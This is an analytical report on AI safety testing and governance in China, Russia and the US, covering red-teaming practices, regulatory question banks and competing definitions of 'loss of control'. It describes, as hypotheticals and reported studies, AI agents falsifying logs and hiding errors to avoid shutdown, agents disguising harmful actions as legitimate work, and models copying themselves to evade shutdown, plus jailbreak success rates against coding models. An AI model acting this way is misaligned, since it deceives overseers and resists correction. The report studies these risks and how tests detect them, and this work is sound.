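*State funding favoured other terms.* Chesalov and colleagues report that a 2021 government competition for AI research centres covered "strong" AI, trusted AI and ethics. A team that wanted to study alignment would have had good reason to describe its work in one of these terms. This explanation fits the evidence best because it also helps explain why philosophers discuss alignment as a matter of ethics and engineers discuss protection against attacks as a matter of trust.

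*Few Russian organisations build large models.* *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by the team behind Sber's language models, attributes the limited development of such models specifically for Russian mainly to the computing power required. Kosenko and colleagues relied largely on foreign models, including several from Meta. Researchers without a very capable model of their own have fewer chances to observe unexpected behaviour, but they can study models that others have released or do philosophical work, which needs no computing power.

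Emigration may have kept Russian alignment research small, but it cannot explain why the field started under other names, because the government chose its research headings in 2021, before the wave of departures. Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had left the country that year. Some of them may have been interested in alignment, and people who join English-language programmes can easily continue their careers abroad.

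## Red-teaming as attack, as examination and as penetration test

Developers who train a model to behave well still have to find out whether the training worked. English speakers often call this work red-teaming, but three features distinguish it from other kinds of testing:

- *Opponents.* The testers behave like people who want the system to fail.
- *Unlisted failures.* They search for problems that nobody wrote down in advance.
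- *Changes.* The developer uses their findings to repair or redesign the system.

The red-teaming guide from Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) makes the adversarial part explicit by listing an "attack planner" first among the team's roles.

An examination uses set questions on a known syllabus and produces a score. A company that runs the same stored prompts on all its new models is examining them, even if it calls this red-teaming. In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system as a criminal would, usually within agreed limits, and report how they got in. Because they focus on what an intruder could do, they may overlook what the system does wrong without one.

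The usual Chinese translation of red-teaming is 红队测试, "red-team testing". The colour can mislead, because in Chinese military exercises red is the home side and blue plays the enemy. Some Chinese companies therefore call the staff who attack the company's own systems 蓝军, "blue army".

### The Chinese question bank

Chinese regulators rely on the test question bank (测试题库), which is closer to an examination. GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard for generative AI services, describes three banks.

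| Bank | Minimum size | Required coverage | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 questions | All 31 listed risks, with 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others | At least 90 percent of answers free of every listed risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | The 17 political and discrimination risks, with 20 questions each | At least 95 percent refused |
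| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and religion, as well as gender, age and health, with 20 questions each | At most 5 percent refused |

Without the last bank, a model could do very well by refusing everything. Testers have to update all three banks at least once a month.

To score a model, testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the main bank and judge the answers by hand. They also draw at least 1,000 and check the answers with keyword filters or a classification model. The model has to reach 90 percent on both checks. To test refusals, people check the model's responses to at least 300 questions from each of the other two banks.

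A Russian talk on certification gives a formula for how precise such a score is. Los (2026), in *О становлении отечественной системы сертификации технологий ИИ*, proposes comparing a model's answers with reference answers. If a share p of M answers is correct, the 95 percent confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ M)

In the talk's example, a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, so its true rate probably lies between 84.1 and 95.9 percent. With 1,000 questions from a much larger bank, the margin shrinks to about 1.9 percentage points, so the Chinese sample is large enough for a fairly precise score. But the formula is for random samples, and a sample from the bank can show only how the model would do on the rest of the bank, not how it would do in situations the question writers did not think of.

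The pass marks also apply to the whole test, not to each risk. A risk with 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 makes up 2.5 percent of it, so a model could fail all 50 and still expect to pass. In the refusal bank, if a risk has 20 of the 500 questions, a model could answer all 20 and still refuse 96 percent of the bank. In principle, a model could fail completely on one political risk and pass both tests, although a regulator who noticed the pattern would be unlikely to ignore it.

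### Its place in filing

The question banks support the filing (备案) that a public chatbot needs before launch. The main text requires the 90 percent threshold, but the numbers of questions and the rules for drawing them are in an appendix marked "for reference", so a company has more freedom in how it tests than in the result it must reach. The company must also have a procedure for repeating its safety assessment after important updates to the model.

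The system resembles a school examination because the topics, the minimum number of questions on each and the pass mark are fixed beforehand. Monthly updates add new questions but no new topics. A few topics are open-ended, such as "other content prohibited by laws", but even these concern only what the model produces.

The standard does have some features of red-teaming. It suggests that developers build another bank during training, with questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs". To build it, they have to look for the model's weaknesses as an opponent would. They then use the questions to improve the model and test it again. The required security audits and checks for backdoors also go beyond the 31 risks. But the tests of the model's answers cover only those risks and whether the model refuses the right questions.

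Observers disagree about whether to call this red-teaming. Colville applies the term, in quotation marks, to the 2,000 questions. Zhang Linghan, a professor who heads an AI governance institute at a Chinese law university, evidently uses it to mean something else. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, Zhang says that Chinese regulation of the most advanced AI does not require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". If Zhang is right, a company can meet every filing requirement without red-teaming its model in the full sense.

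### Three chatbots and a sample question

Colville ran a small check on what the examination rewards by asking three chatbots, Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek's R1-0528, about Uyghur cultural exchanges. The topic came from sample questions that a body involved in drafting the standard had helped to write. Zhipu's model was also asked one of the sample questions about democratisation in Taiwan, and replied that no such process existed.

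The stock replies from Zhipu and DeepSeek show a weakness in the scoring. A model should answer questions about ethnicity. A reply that praises government policy but names no exchange programme gives the user no useful information, yet a tester could reasonably count it as an answer rather than a refusal. The reply also contains none of the 31 risks, unless the tester marks it down as unhelpful.

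The test has several limits. Colville reports asking all three models one question and Zhipu's model one more, all in English. Colville doesn't say how many times each was tried, although chatbots often vary their answers, and includes no foreign model for comparison. Colville reached DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter, an outside provider, so the results may differ from those in DeepSeek's own app, where the company can add filters. The cause of the answers is also unclear, and could be the question bank, the training data or the company's own caution. Because the questions came from a known list, Colville was checking the effects of the examination, not red-teaming the models.

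### CAICT's evaluations

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, runs voluntary tests for companies and calls them 安全基准测试, "safety benchmark testing". The 2025 tests of 15 coding models came closer to red-teaming than the question bank, because CAICT tried to get harmful code out of the models. According to AI Safety in China, 9.5 percent of outputs could have caused real harm without editing. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of the more advanced attempts to bypass their safeguards. When testers asked them to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, they resisted 53.7 percent of the time.

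According to ChinAI, CAICT also reported in November 2025 that one Chinese reasoning model produced three times as much harmful content when testers tried to lure it into doing so. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, 6 percent of the reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories. A tester who uses the question bank and reads only final answers could miss this.

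The report also includes an example of an unlisted failure. Researchers at Peking University found that a harmless question about a data structure or strings of random characters could send R1 into endless reasoning. A list of forbidden topics would not have helped find this fault, because the question was neither political nor malicious.

CAICT published most of its results without naming the models, so outsiders cannot easily check whether a developer fixed the faults, the part of red-teaming that matters most to users.

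The 2026 programme has five categories. ChinAI picks out one test in each.

| Category | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Internal safety of AI | Safety of coding models |
| AI platforms | Trustworthiness of a platform for developing large models |
| AI applications | Safety of AI smartphones |
| Use of AI to improve safety | Automated safety tests for agents |
| AI infrastructure | How much coding AI does autonomously |

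Companies registered for tests in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publicise results. A separate evaluation covers "skills", the add-on packages that teach AI agents particular tasks. According to GMT8 Press (2026), it combines document review, technical testing and expert review, with results due in July. Certificates encourage companies to take part, but also to prepare for the announced tests, as students do for an exam.

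Colville notes that the December 2024 industry pledge mentions red-teaming. A signatory that took this seriously could do open-ended work well beyond the regulator's list, but a signatory could also do very little, since the pledge is voluntary.

### Russian terms for the practice

Russian specialists have several names for this kind of testing:

- *red team*, usually left in Latin letters
- тестирование на проникновение, "penetration testing", which security staff shorten to пентест (*pentest*)
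- состязательное тестирование, "adversarial testing"
- моделирование действий нарушителя, "modelling an intruder's actions"

All of these terms suggest an attacker. The clearest definition is in a footnote to the Bank of Russia's methodological recommendations (2026) on AI security in finance. It defines red-team testing as simulating the actions of a security violator under controlled conditions, "in accordance with predefined scenarios". This definition includes an attacker but excludes much of the search for unanticipated failures, because the scenarios are written before the test starts.

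The central bank treats penetration testing of the AI model as a separate measure. It recommends that testers use the eight attack methods described in the same document, which include poisoned training data and hidden backdoors. It recommends penetration testing against only two of the eight threats it lists, which are that outsiders will learn how the model is built and that they will manipulate its behaviour.

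Elsewhere, the document lists taking part in a bug bounty among the reasons to trust an outside supplier's model. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find, are the most open-ended practice in the document. Bounty hunters follow no script, so they may find problems that the bank's scenarios leave out. Bank of Russia's *AI security in finance* (2026), which announced the recommendations, describes them as the regulator's first document to systematise the risks of adopting AI.

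### Who does the testing in Russia

Much of the work takes place in the AI security consortium that ISP RAS helped found. *Тестирование технологий искусственного интеллекта* (Ganelin, 2025) lists the members of the consortium's testing group, including ISP RAS, the Academy of Cryptography, the technical university RTU MIREA, and the security companies Gazinformservice and Swordfish Security. At the time, the group aimed to test products for a register of trusted AI. Los complained in 2026 that no such register existed.

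The group later produced a testing method, which Basharin, a senior manager at Swordfish, presented in May 2026. Its 117 requirements are the consortium's own, although they draw on FSTEC's rules, including the coincidentally numbered Order 117. The method schedules red-teaming just before release, when findings can still change the product. Basharin estimates that software can do 70 to 80 percent of the checking. Experts do the rest, including scenario-based red-teaming, in which they follow an attack through several stages, from a malicious input to stolen data. By combining several weaknesses, they may discover one that nobody had listed. This is the closest Russian equivalent to red-teaming in the English sense.

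ISP RAS also includes penetration testing in its draft national standard for secure AI software. Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov name "Red Team" tools among those a developer would need, and define them as tools for modelling how attackers behave. They list tools for testing a model's robustness separately.

The institute also has its own form of examination, GRACE-LLM, which it built with a state academy. The system can question more than 50 language models and rewords the questions in more than ten ways. Its question sets include SLAVA, the benchmark on history and politics. Rewording helps show whether a model has merely memorised the expected answer, a problem that the Chinese standard addresses with monthly updates.

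Other organisations mainly produce lists of threats. *Безопасность искусственного интеллекта* (Shoitov, 2025), a digital ministry presentation, mentions Sber's model of threats to AI and a Gazinformservice list that matches 61 threats with 141 available solutions. University researchers follow the English literature more closely. *Adversarial testing of large language models*, a Russian paper, cites both an international survey of red-teaming and "About AI Red Team", a 2023 article by Dmitry Namiot and Elena Zubareva. Namiot's *Искусственный Интеллект в Кибербезопасности. Хроника. Выпуск 10* (2026) refers to a Moscow State University master's programme on AI in cybersecurity, which may train some of the people needed for this work.

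The Russian market for products that protect language models is still small. Orion soft forecasts that it may exceed 1 billion roubles by the end of 2026 (TASS, *Russian market for LLM protection solutions may exceed $13.89 mln in 2026*, 2026). The company sells infrastructure software to businesses, so it has little reason to underestimate demand.

### Whether Russian rules require it

FSTEC's Order 117 requires information to be protected when government systems use AI, but neither of the two points on AI that Basharin summarises mentions red-teaming. An agency could use red-teaming or other checks to show that its protection works.

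In December 2025 FSTEC added AI to its database of security threats for the first time. www1.ru (2025) reports that the new entries cover models, training data and the search systems that supply a model with documents, as well as attacks such as altering an agent's settings. Organisations with a legal duty to protect their systems have to use the database to identify which threats to consider, which is different from having someone try to carry them out.

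Russia's draft AI law of March 2026 came closer to an open-ended search. Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* (2026) describes a duty to test for unlawful uses. Legislators later dropped this duty, which would have required operators to think of such uses themselves because it set no fixed list of questions.

The government also plans to develop software that checks AI systems for threats to national security and defence, according to Realnoe Vremya's *AI will be trained on government data*. This would follow research in 2025 and 2026 on how to analyse models trained on government data.

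### An agent that passes every question

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. In testing, the model answered every listed question correctly, including one about whether falsifying records is acceptable. At work, without anyone attacking it, the agent pays one invoice twice and then edits the log to hide the mistake, because it has read that staff will switch off any agent that makes errors.

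Chinese researchers have observed similar behaviour in experiments. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a study by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile that gave ten advanced models tasks they could complete only by doing something harmful. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. Some agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid errors.

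| Practice | What testers observe | Would they find the false log? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese question bank | Answers to questions | No |
| CAICT's 2025 coding tests | Code and explanations of code | No |
| CAICT's 2026 evaluation of skills | Permissions, audits and whether people can stop a skill | Possibly, if the audit compares the log with the actual payments |
| Bank of Russia's penetration test | The model's response to known attacks | Only if an attack triggers the same behaviour |
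| Russian consortium's scenario-based red-teaming | What an attacker can achieve through the agent | Only if the scenario includes this behaviour |
| Open-ended red-teaming of the agent | Everything the agent does in a realistic trial | Probably, if testers give it a reason to hide a mistake |

The Russian tests would be better than the Chinese question bank at finding an outsider who tricks the agent into paying a false invoice, and worse at finding a chatbot that insults an ethnic group. Neither was designed for an agent that causes the trouble itself. The Bank of Russia does recommend that where AI acts automatically in critical processes such as payments and the risk is high, a person should check the results and be able to change them. This might limit the damage, because an employee who compared the payments with the invoices would notice the second payment even if the log looked normal.

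Both countries plan to test agents more thoroughly. Basharin expects the next version of the consortium's method to cover limits on an agent's autonomy, reward hacking and trials in a simulated environment. China's TC260 published a 90-page report on agents in spring 2026. The report identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, including one on security testing.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have built a system, AutoControl Arena, that generates such trials automatically. A language model writes the dialogue in each trial, but the files and databases run as real code, so testers can see what an agent has changed. In the Fudan tests, weaker agents mostly caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate work. Testers of capable agents therefore need to inspect the files and databases directly, because an agent's account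 of its work may be false.

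## Loss of control in the American and Chinese glossaries

American and Chinese experts have each published a definition of "loss of control" for their talks with one another, and the Chinese definition covers many more cases. The Chinese term is 失控 (*shikong*), which people also use for a skidding car or an outburst of temper. Specialists could disagree about whether anyone has lost control of an AI agent that pays an invoice twice and then edits the log to hide it.

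### How the glossaries came about

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held a track-two dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Track-two talks bring together experts who do not represent their governments. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the American participant R. David Edelman says the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust, and that governments have "total deniability" about its results.

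According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the two teams compared the definitions that agencies of each government had published, rather than negotiate a shared set that settled for the lowest common denominator. They discussed the first six terms in Munich in February 2024, among them "unmanned systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". This approach was sensible because separate definitions show where the two sides disagree, while negotiators can often agree on a shared definition only by making it vague enough to hide the disagreement.

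Brookings (2024) published the American glossary on 30 August 2024. The Chinese team's first glossary, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), came out the same year. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that in February 2025 the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them. Both sides published their definitions the following month. "Loss of control" followed on 20 January 2026. According to Tsinghua CISS, the next round of talks, in Munich in February 2026, again worked on clarifying terms related to loss of control.

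Neither definition is official. The American experts quoted government publications where they could, but cited none for "loss of control". Li Qiang, director of the military law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the Chinese entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

### The two definitions

In the American glossary, loss of control is a situation in which humans "are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". The entry lists misalignment, deception, self-improvement and self-replication as possible causes. These are only examples, so the definition would also cover a system that nobody could stop because a switch was broken.

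Li notes that Chinese literature has no established definition of 失控 for AI, and so works from the ordinary meaning of "control", which is to keep something within bounds. Anything less is a loss of control, whether the system stops following rules or human wishes or people lose the ability to operate and manage it. Either is enough under Li's definition, which applies when the system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives" or when humans cannot exercise "effective oversight and intervention".

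The part of the Chinese definition about oversight and intervention is very close to the American definition. The part about objectives is much wider, because a system can miss its objectives while people can still stop it. A system that meets the American definition will therefore almost always meet the Chinese one, but many systems meet only the Chinese one.

Li's definition also overlaps with "reliability", which the Chinese team's 2024 glossary defines as operating consistently in line with intended goals under various conditions. Taken together, the two entries imply that any unreliable system is out of control, even a translation app that mistranslates a menu. The American glossary has a separate term, "governability", for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that causes them, so an American expert could call a system faulty but governable.

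Other English definitions are closer to the American one. A developer's August 2025 safety framework, hosted by the AI evaluator METR (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2025* uses a stricter definition, which describes a situation with no clear way to regain control. A model that ignored its operators for an hour and then obeyed would meet both glossaries' definitions, but probably not the report's.

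A good argument for a wide definition is that a serious loss of control might well begin with a system that pursues the wrong objective while people can still switch it off, which is the best time to act. But officials need different names for an early warning and an emergency if they are to respond to them differently. Li's entry ends with a diagram that relates the level of control to the level of risk and marks "absolute control" and "loss of control". A definition with several grades would have fitted this diagram better than one that only separates control from its absence.

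### Three cases

Three invented cases show how the definitions differ in practice:

- A hospital's AI system confuses two wards and sends patients to the wrong beds. A nurse notices and switches it off at once.
- A model learns that staff plan to shut it down, copies itself to another server and keeps running.
- Terrorists use a model to learn how to make a chemical weapon.

| Case | American definition | Chinese entry |
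|---|---|---|
| Faulty hospital system | No, because staff can direct and stop it | Yes, because it did not follow the intended objective |
| Model that evades shutdown | Yes | Yes |
| Terrorists who use a model's weapons knowledge | No, because the model does what its users want | Yes, because the entry lists this as a type of loss of control |

If both countries counted loss-of-control incidents, only China's count would include the hospital's error. Ordinary faults are far more common than cases of models evading shutdown, so the Chinese total could be many times higher even if the two countries' systems were equally safe.

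The experts agree that a model that evades shutdown counts as loss of control, and this is also the case most English-speaking researchers have in mind. The American entry and the Chinese policy document that Li quotes both explicitly mention self-replication. The experts may still disagree about how urgent the risk is, since CAICT ranked it below everyday data leaks.

The terrorists are the hardest case, because Li's own definition doesn't clearly cover them. Their model pursues the objective they gave it, and they can stop it whenever they like. The definition would cover them if "human-intended objectives" meant those of the developer or of society as a whole, but then every misuse would be a loss of control, including a student getting a chatbot to write an essay.

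A RAND study of three models released in 2024 illustrates the difficulty. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, summarises it in a chapter of *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a CISS report on the misuse of AI by non-state groups. The models gave relatively accurate guidance on a task relevant to biological weapons. This is alarming, but the problem was the models' helpfulness, and the researchers were in control of them throughout.

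The American definition has a gap here too, because it doesn't specify which humans must be able to direct or oversee the system. Once a company has released a model's weights, it can neither direct nor oversee the copies that other people run. Every downloaded copy therefore counts as out of control if "humans" means the developer, but if it means anyone at all, even a model directed by terrorists counts as under control.

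Not all Chinese experts classify the terrorists' case as loss of control, as Li's entry does. The CISS report on non-state groups, to which Li contributed a chapter, calls it 滥用 ("abuse"). In an interview translated by Pekingnology (2026), Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, also separates malicious use from loss of control, which he considers the most worrying kind of risk. The entry's classification comes from the document that Li used as a source.

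### The passages from Framework 2.0

Version 2.0 of TC260's AI safety framework includes a risk headed 核生化导武器知识、能力失控, which means loss of control over knowledge of, and capabilities for, nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. According to the passage, AI developers train models on very broad data, which includes basic theory about such weapons. Extremists could combine this with a function that lets a model look up documents, and learn to design, make and use the weapons. Existing control systems would then stop working.

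In this heading, the weapons knowledge is out of control, not the AI. The idea resembles nuclear non-proliferation, in which governments try to keep dangerous materials and skills away from other groups. In the CISS report on non-state groups, Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at the centre, describes how that system restricts key materials and makes each state answerable for the laboratories, companies and individuals on its territory. A government can lose control of weapons knowledge in the same sense that it can lose control of a stock of uranium. This is a valid use of 失控, but it differs from the one Li was defining. Li's entry combines the two senses, probably because they share the same word.

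Another passage from the framework describes how AI might escape human control. It might make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humanity for control. Li quotes this passage as a reference and derives the general definition from it, but that definition also covers far less extreme cases, such as a misprogrammed hospital system.

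Li takes a third type, "behavioural" loss of control, from a 2025 white paper on AI agents. In this type, an agent leaves its planned course because of a badly matched objective, poor resource management or gradual drift, with unpredictable physical consequences. The word "physical" would exclude the agent that falsified its log, unless the false entry led to physical harm, but the general definition would include that agent, since nobody intended it to hide its mistakes.

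The entry's countermeasures are as varied as its risks, and include regular tests by developers for possible loss of control, emergency response, stricter management of what people use AI for, and safety guardrails. Guardrails could stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, but would do little about a model that had already copied itself to a server outside its developer's control.

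### The entry in Chinese and English

CISS printed the entry in both languages. The two versions of the definition match closely, but the surrounding passages differ.

| Chinese | Literal meaning | English version |
|---|---|---|
| 目标函数失配 | Mismatch of the objective function | "objective-function misalignment" |
| 操纵 | Operate, steer | "manipulate" |
| 不排除 | Cannot be ruled out | "may" |
| 失控风险 | Risks of loss of control | "uncontrolled risks" |
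| 如不能有效管控 | If there is no effective control | "Without insufficient management" |
| 开发者定期进行测试 | Developers test regularly | "Developers will be required to conduct regular testing" |

An objective function is the formula a system tries to maximise. 失配 is an engineer's word for two things that do not match, such as the electrical properties of a cable and an aerial. "Misalignment" is a fair translation, because a formula that doesn't match what people want is a standard example of an alignment problem. But the English word also brings to mind the wider debate about AI with goals of its own, and it appears in the American definition too. Someone who reads only the English versions will therefore think the two teams share more vocabulary than they do.

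The translator must have intended "without sufficient management", but wrote "without insufficient management", which reverses the meaning. Most readers will notice and correct this, but they are less likely to notice that "management" has replaced 管控, which combines "manage" and "control". The English loses the repeated character 控, which appears in both 失控 ("loss of control") and 管控 and helps explain why the weapons passage belongs under its heading.

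"Uncontrolled risks" is also misleading. In English it means risks that nobody is managing, which could include unsafe wiring. The Chinese phrase means the risk that AI itself gets out of control. China Daily uses "runaway risks", which is closer to the Chinese, and AI Safety in China uses "uncontrollable risks" in its summary of a report from the World Internet Conference. An English reader who saw all three phrases might not realise that they could stand for the same Chinese term.

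The sentence about testing could matter most to a foreign government, because it is a recommendation in Chinese but a future legal duty in English. Elsewhere the English version adds "we" to Chinese sentences that have no subject, so a recommendation to guard against loss of control becomes "We strictly prevent" it. Unlike the Chinese version, the English version also labels each measure as coming from Framework 2.0. A reader of the English version could easily conclude that China already requires developers to test for loss of control, although the framework is voluntary.

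In the passage on self-awareness, the Chinese heading puts the term in quotation marks, which suggests some distance from the idea, and the English heading drops them. The Chinese then lists self-awareness and the search for power one after the other, whereas in the English the earlier steps "could drive" AI to seek power. Each small change makes the scenario sound a little more definite in English.

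### The analogy with state responsibility

Li suggests two tests from international law could also help define control over AI. Lawyers use them to decide whether a state is responsible for what an armed group does. A state has "overall control" of a group if it funds, trains, equips or supports the group and also helps organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" concerns particular acts and, in Li's summary, requires proof that the state directly ordered them. Li proposes applying both tests by analogy, with an AI system in place of the armed group.

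The International Court of Justice used the stricter test, effective control, in a 1986 case about American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. It found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the rebels, but that this was not enough to make it responsible for their crimes. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted the looser test, overall control, in its 1999 appeal judgment against Duško Tadić. Li describes effective control slightly too narrowly, because a state that controlled the operation in which a crime took place can be responsible even if it did not directly order the crime.

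The analogy captures a useful distinction between overall and effective control. A company that chooses an AI agent's tasks and tools has something like overall control of it, while a manager who approves each payment has something like effective control. Many disputes about "human control" are about which of these two kinds of control people want.

However, the analogy fails as a test for loss of control. Courts use these tests after the event to decide who is responsible for an act, while safety engineers need to know whether anyone can still stop the system. Under the overall control test, the developer of the model that evades shutdown still controls it, because the developer trained it, equipped it and planned its work. Under the stricter effective control test, nobody controls an agent that sorts a person's email overnight, because nobody ordered each action, even though the owner could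 stop the agent at any time.

Both tests also make a state less responsible when it has less control. This is tolerable for an armed group, because a court can still try the group's commanders. An AI system has no commander to try, so a developer could escape responsibility precisely because it had failed to control its system. Lawyers who borrowed these tests for AI would need to add a rule that whoever loses control of a system remains responsible for it.

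### Human control of weapons and decisions

The two teams had already compared ideas of control over weapons in their 2024 glossaries. The American glossary gives "meaningful human control" three components: operators make informed and conscious decisions, they know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and designers and trainers have made sure that people can control the weapon effectively. The Chinese glossary describes human confirmation at critical points, such as during target verification and just before a strike. According to the Chinese glossary, the phrase comes from scholars and is not an official military term.

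A person could confirm every strike and still fail the American test, for example by pressing "yes" without enough information about the target. An outsider can check confirmation more easily because a weapon can record it, but the record wouldn't show whether the person understood the decision.

The Chinese glossary also quotes the Chinese government's description of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have at least five features. They are lethal, operate without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once activated, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that humans cannot predict. Since a weapon needs all five, one that an operator could switch off would not be unacceptable, even if it chose its targets badly. Under Li's later entry, the same weapon would be out of control if it attacked targets that nobody intended. Governments have a reason to keep the weapons description narrow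 because it is meant to decide what states should prohibit, whereas Li's definition has no such consequence.

Russian texts mostly discuss human control as a person's role in a particular decision. The Bank of Russia's advice on checking AI results, Avetisyan's objection to letting AI make final decisions about lives or health, and the March 2026 draft law's duty to suspend dangerous systems all assume an operator who can still step in. They would help with the faulty hospital system, but not with a model that had already escaped its operator's control.

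### Catastrophic and existential risk

The American glossary defines its two terms for extreme risk with numbers. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would do at least one of the following:

- permanently harm at least 20 percent of a nation's population
- immediately make at least 50 percent of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable, even if only for a time

An existential risk has the same thresholds for the whole world. With about 8.2 billion people alive, 20 percent is about 1.6 billion.

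The glossary's source for the figures is *How Much Is Enough?*, a book by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith about American defence planning in the 1960s. Planners at the time used similar numbers for "assured destruction", the damage that the United States had to be able to inflict on the Soviet Union to deter a nuclear attack. They set it at a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry. The thresholds therefore began as an estimate of what would deter a rival government, not of what a country, or humanity, could survive.

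Numerical thresholds make it easier for two governments to agree on whether an event qualifies, but these thresholds produce odd results. Permanent harm to about 80,000 people would be a catastrophe in Iceland, while in China it would take about 280 million. An event that permanently harmed one person in ten in every country, more than 800 million people, would be neither catastrophic nor existential unless it also disabled enough infrastructure or land. A cyberattack that shut down half of a country's infrastructure for an afternoon would count as a catastrophe, because the damage need not last.

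Most English writing on AI safety also uses "existential" differently from the American glossary. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) describes an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", for example through extinction. A plague that killed a quarter of humanity would meet the glossary's definition, but not the institute's if civilisation later recovered. If AI systems permanently took control of the world without causing injury or damage, the institute's definition would probably apply and the glossary's might not. The glossary's thresholds therefore fit a war or a pandemic better than the outcome that loss-of-control researchers fear most.

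In the passages that Li quotes, Framework 2.0 refers to loss-of-control risks that threaten 人类生存发展, "the survival and development of humanity", and gives no figures. The word "development" makes the phrase closer to the institute's idea of humanity's potential than to a count of casualties, although in Chinese policy 发展 also means economic growth. The phrase could include a permanent takeover without deaths, which the American figures might not cover, but officials can't tell from it when a risk is large enough to qualify.

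## What differences in wording mean for international agreements

Two governments can agree to the same wording and expect different things from it. Suppose the United States and China promised to tell each other about every case of "loss of control", and each followed its own experts' definition. China would report many more cases, and its officials might suspect the Americans of hiding theirs. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Colin Kahl, who leads the American side of the track-two dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, said participants realised early on that the lack of shared definitions was a "limiting factor" in understanding each other.

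### The argument that wording obstructs agreement

The argument has three premises:

1. The parties attach different meanings to a term.
2. At least one of them doesn't notice.
3. The difference changes what they have to do.

If all three are true, governments may accuse each other of breaking an agreement that each believes it has kept, or reject one they would have accepted had they understood it. If any is false, the danger is much smaller, because parties who notice a difference can negotiate over it or deliberately leave it unresolved, and a difference that changes nobody's duties can do little harm.

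The Chinese and Russian words for safety, trust and loss of control show that meanings differ. But these are difficult cases, so they don't show how common such differences are across AI policy.

### A comparison of American and Chinese documents

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 documents in their original languages, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They collected laws, standards, government policies, company white papers and technical reports on AI models in April 2024. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know how each country describes its priorities at home.

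The researchers read the documents line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or type of governance they concerned. They adapted their categories from AGORA, an archive of AI policy at Georgetown University. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed in each category, and settled any differences by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency for users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting interested groups |
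| Moderate | Lack of robustness, bias, lack of interpretability, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | External audits, licensing or registration, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, limits on data and computing power, liability, pilot projects |

The term "reliability" means much the same in the United States and China. NIST defines it as performing as required without failure, and Siddiqui and colleagues found similar usage at China's industry ministry and CAICT.

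A shared heading would hide differences within the categories that overlap moderately. Both countries test models for knowledge of dangerous chemicals. CAICT's benchmark grouped this with gambling and pornography under "content security", so a model failed if it produced forbidden text. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model would help someone build a weapon, beyond what they could already find on the internet. A model that repeated a school textbook might fail the Chinese test and pass the American one. Documents from both countries also mention outside auditors, but the American ones present them as desirable in themselves, while the Chinese ones present them as an option for companies that cannot do the work alone.

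The comparison has some weaknesses. Companies produced nearly half of the Chinese passages but only 12 percent of the American ones, so it partly compares Chinese companies with the American government. Much of the American material comes from Biden's order, which President Trump has since revoked. The researchers did not calculate how often two people sorting the passages independently would agree. Their categories were American, and sorting Chinese passages under English headings can make two ideas look more alike than they are.

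The results suggest that differences in meaning are common but far from universal. Agreement was strong on reliability, which engineers had already defined, and weak on privacy and liability, where the two legal systems differ. Better translation would do little to resolve these legal differences.

### The official talks from Geneva to Washington

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

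Even this short principle changes when people summarise it. Kahl describes it as human control of "nuclear launch decisions". In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS writes of keeping nuclear weapons "always under human control". Sun's wording is broader because it could also cover software that guards or maintains the weapons. It is probably a loose summary, since Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

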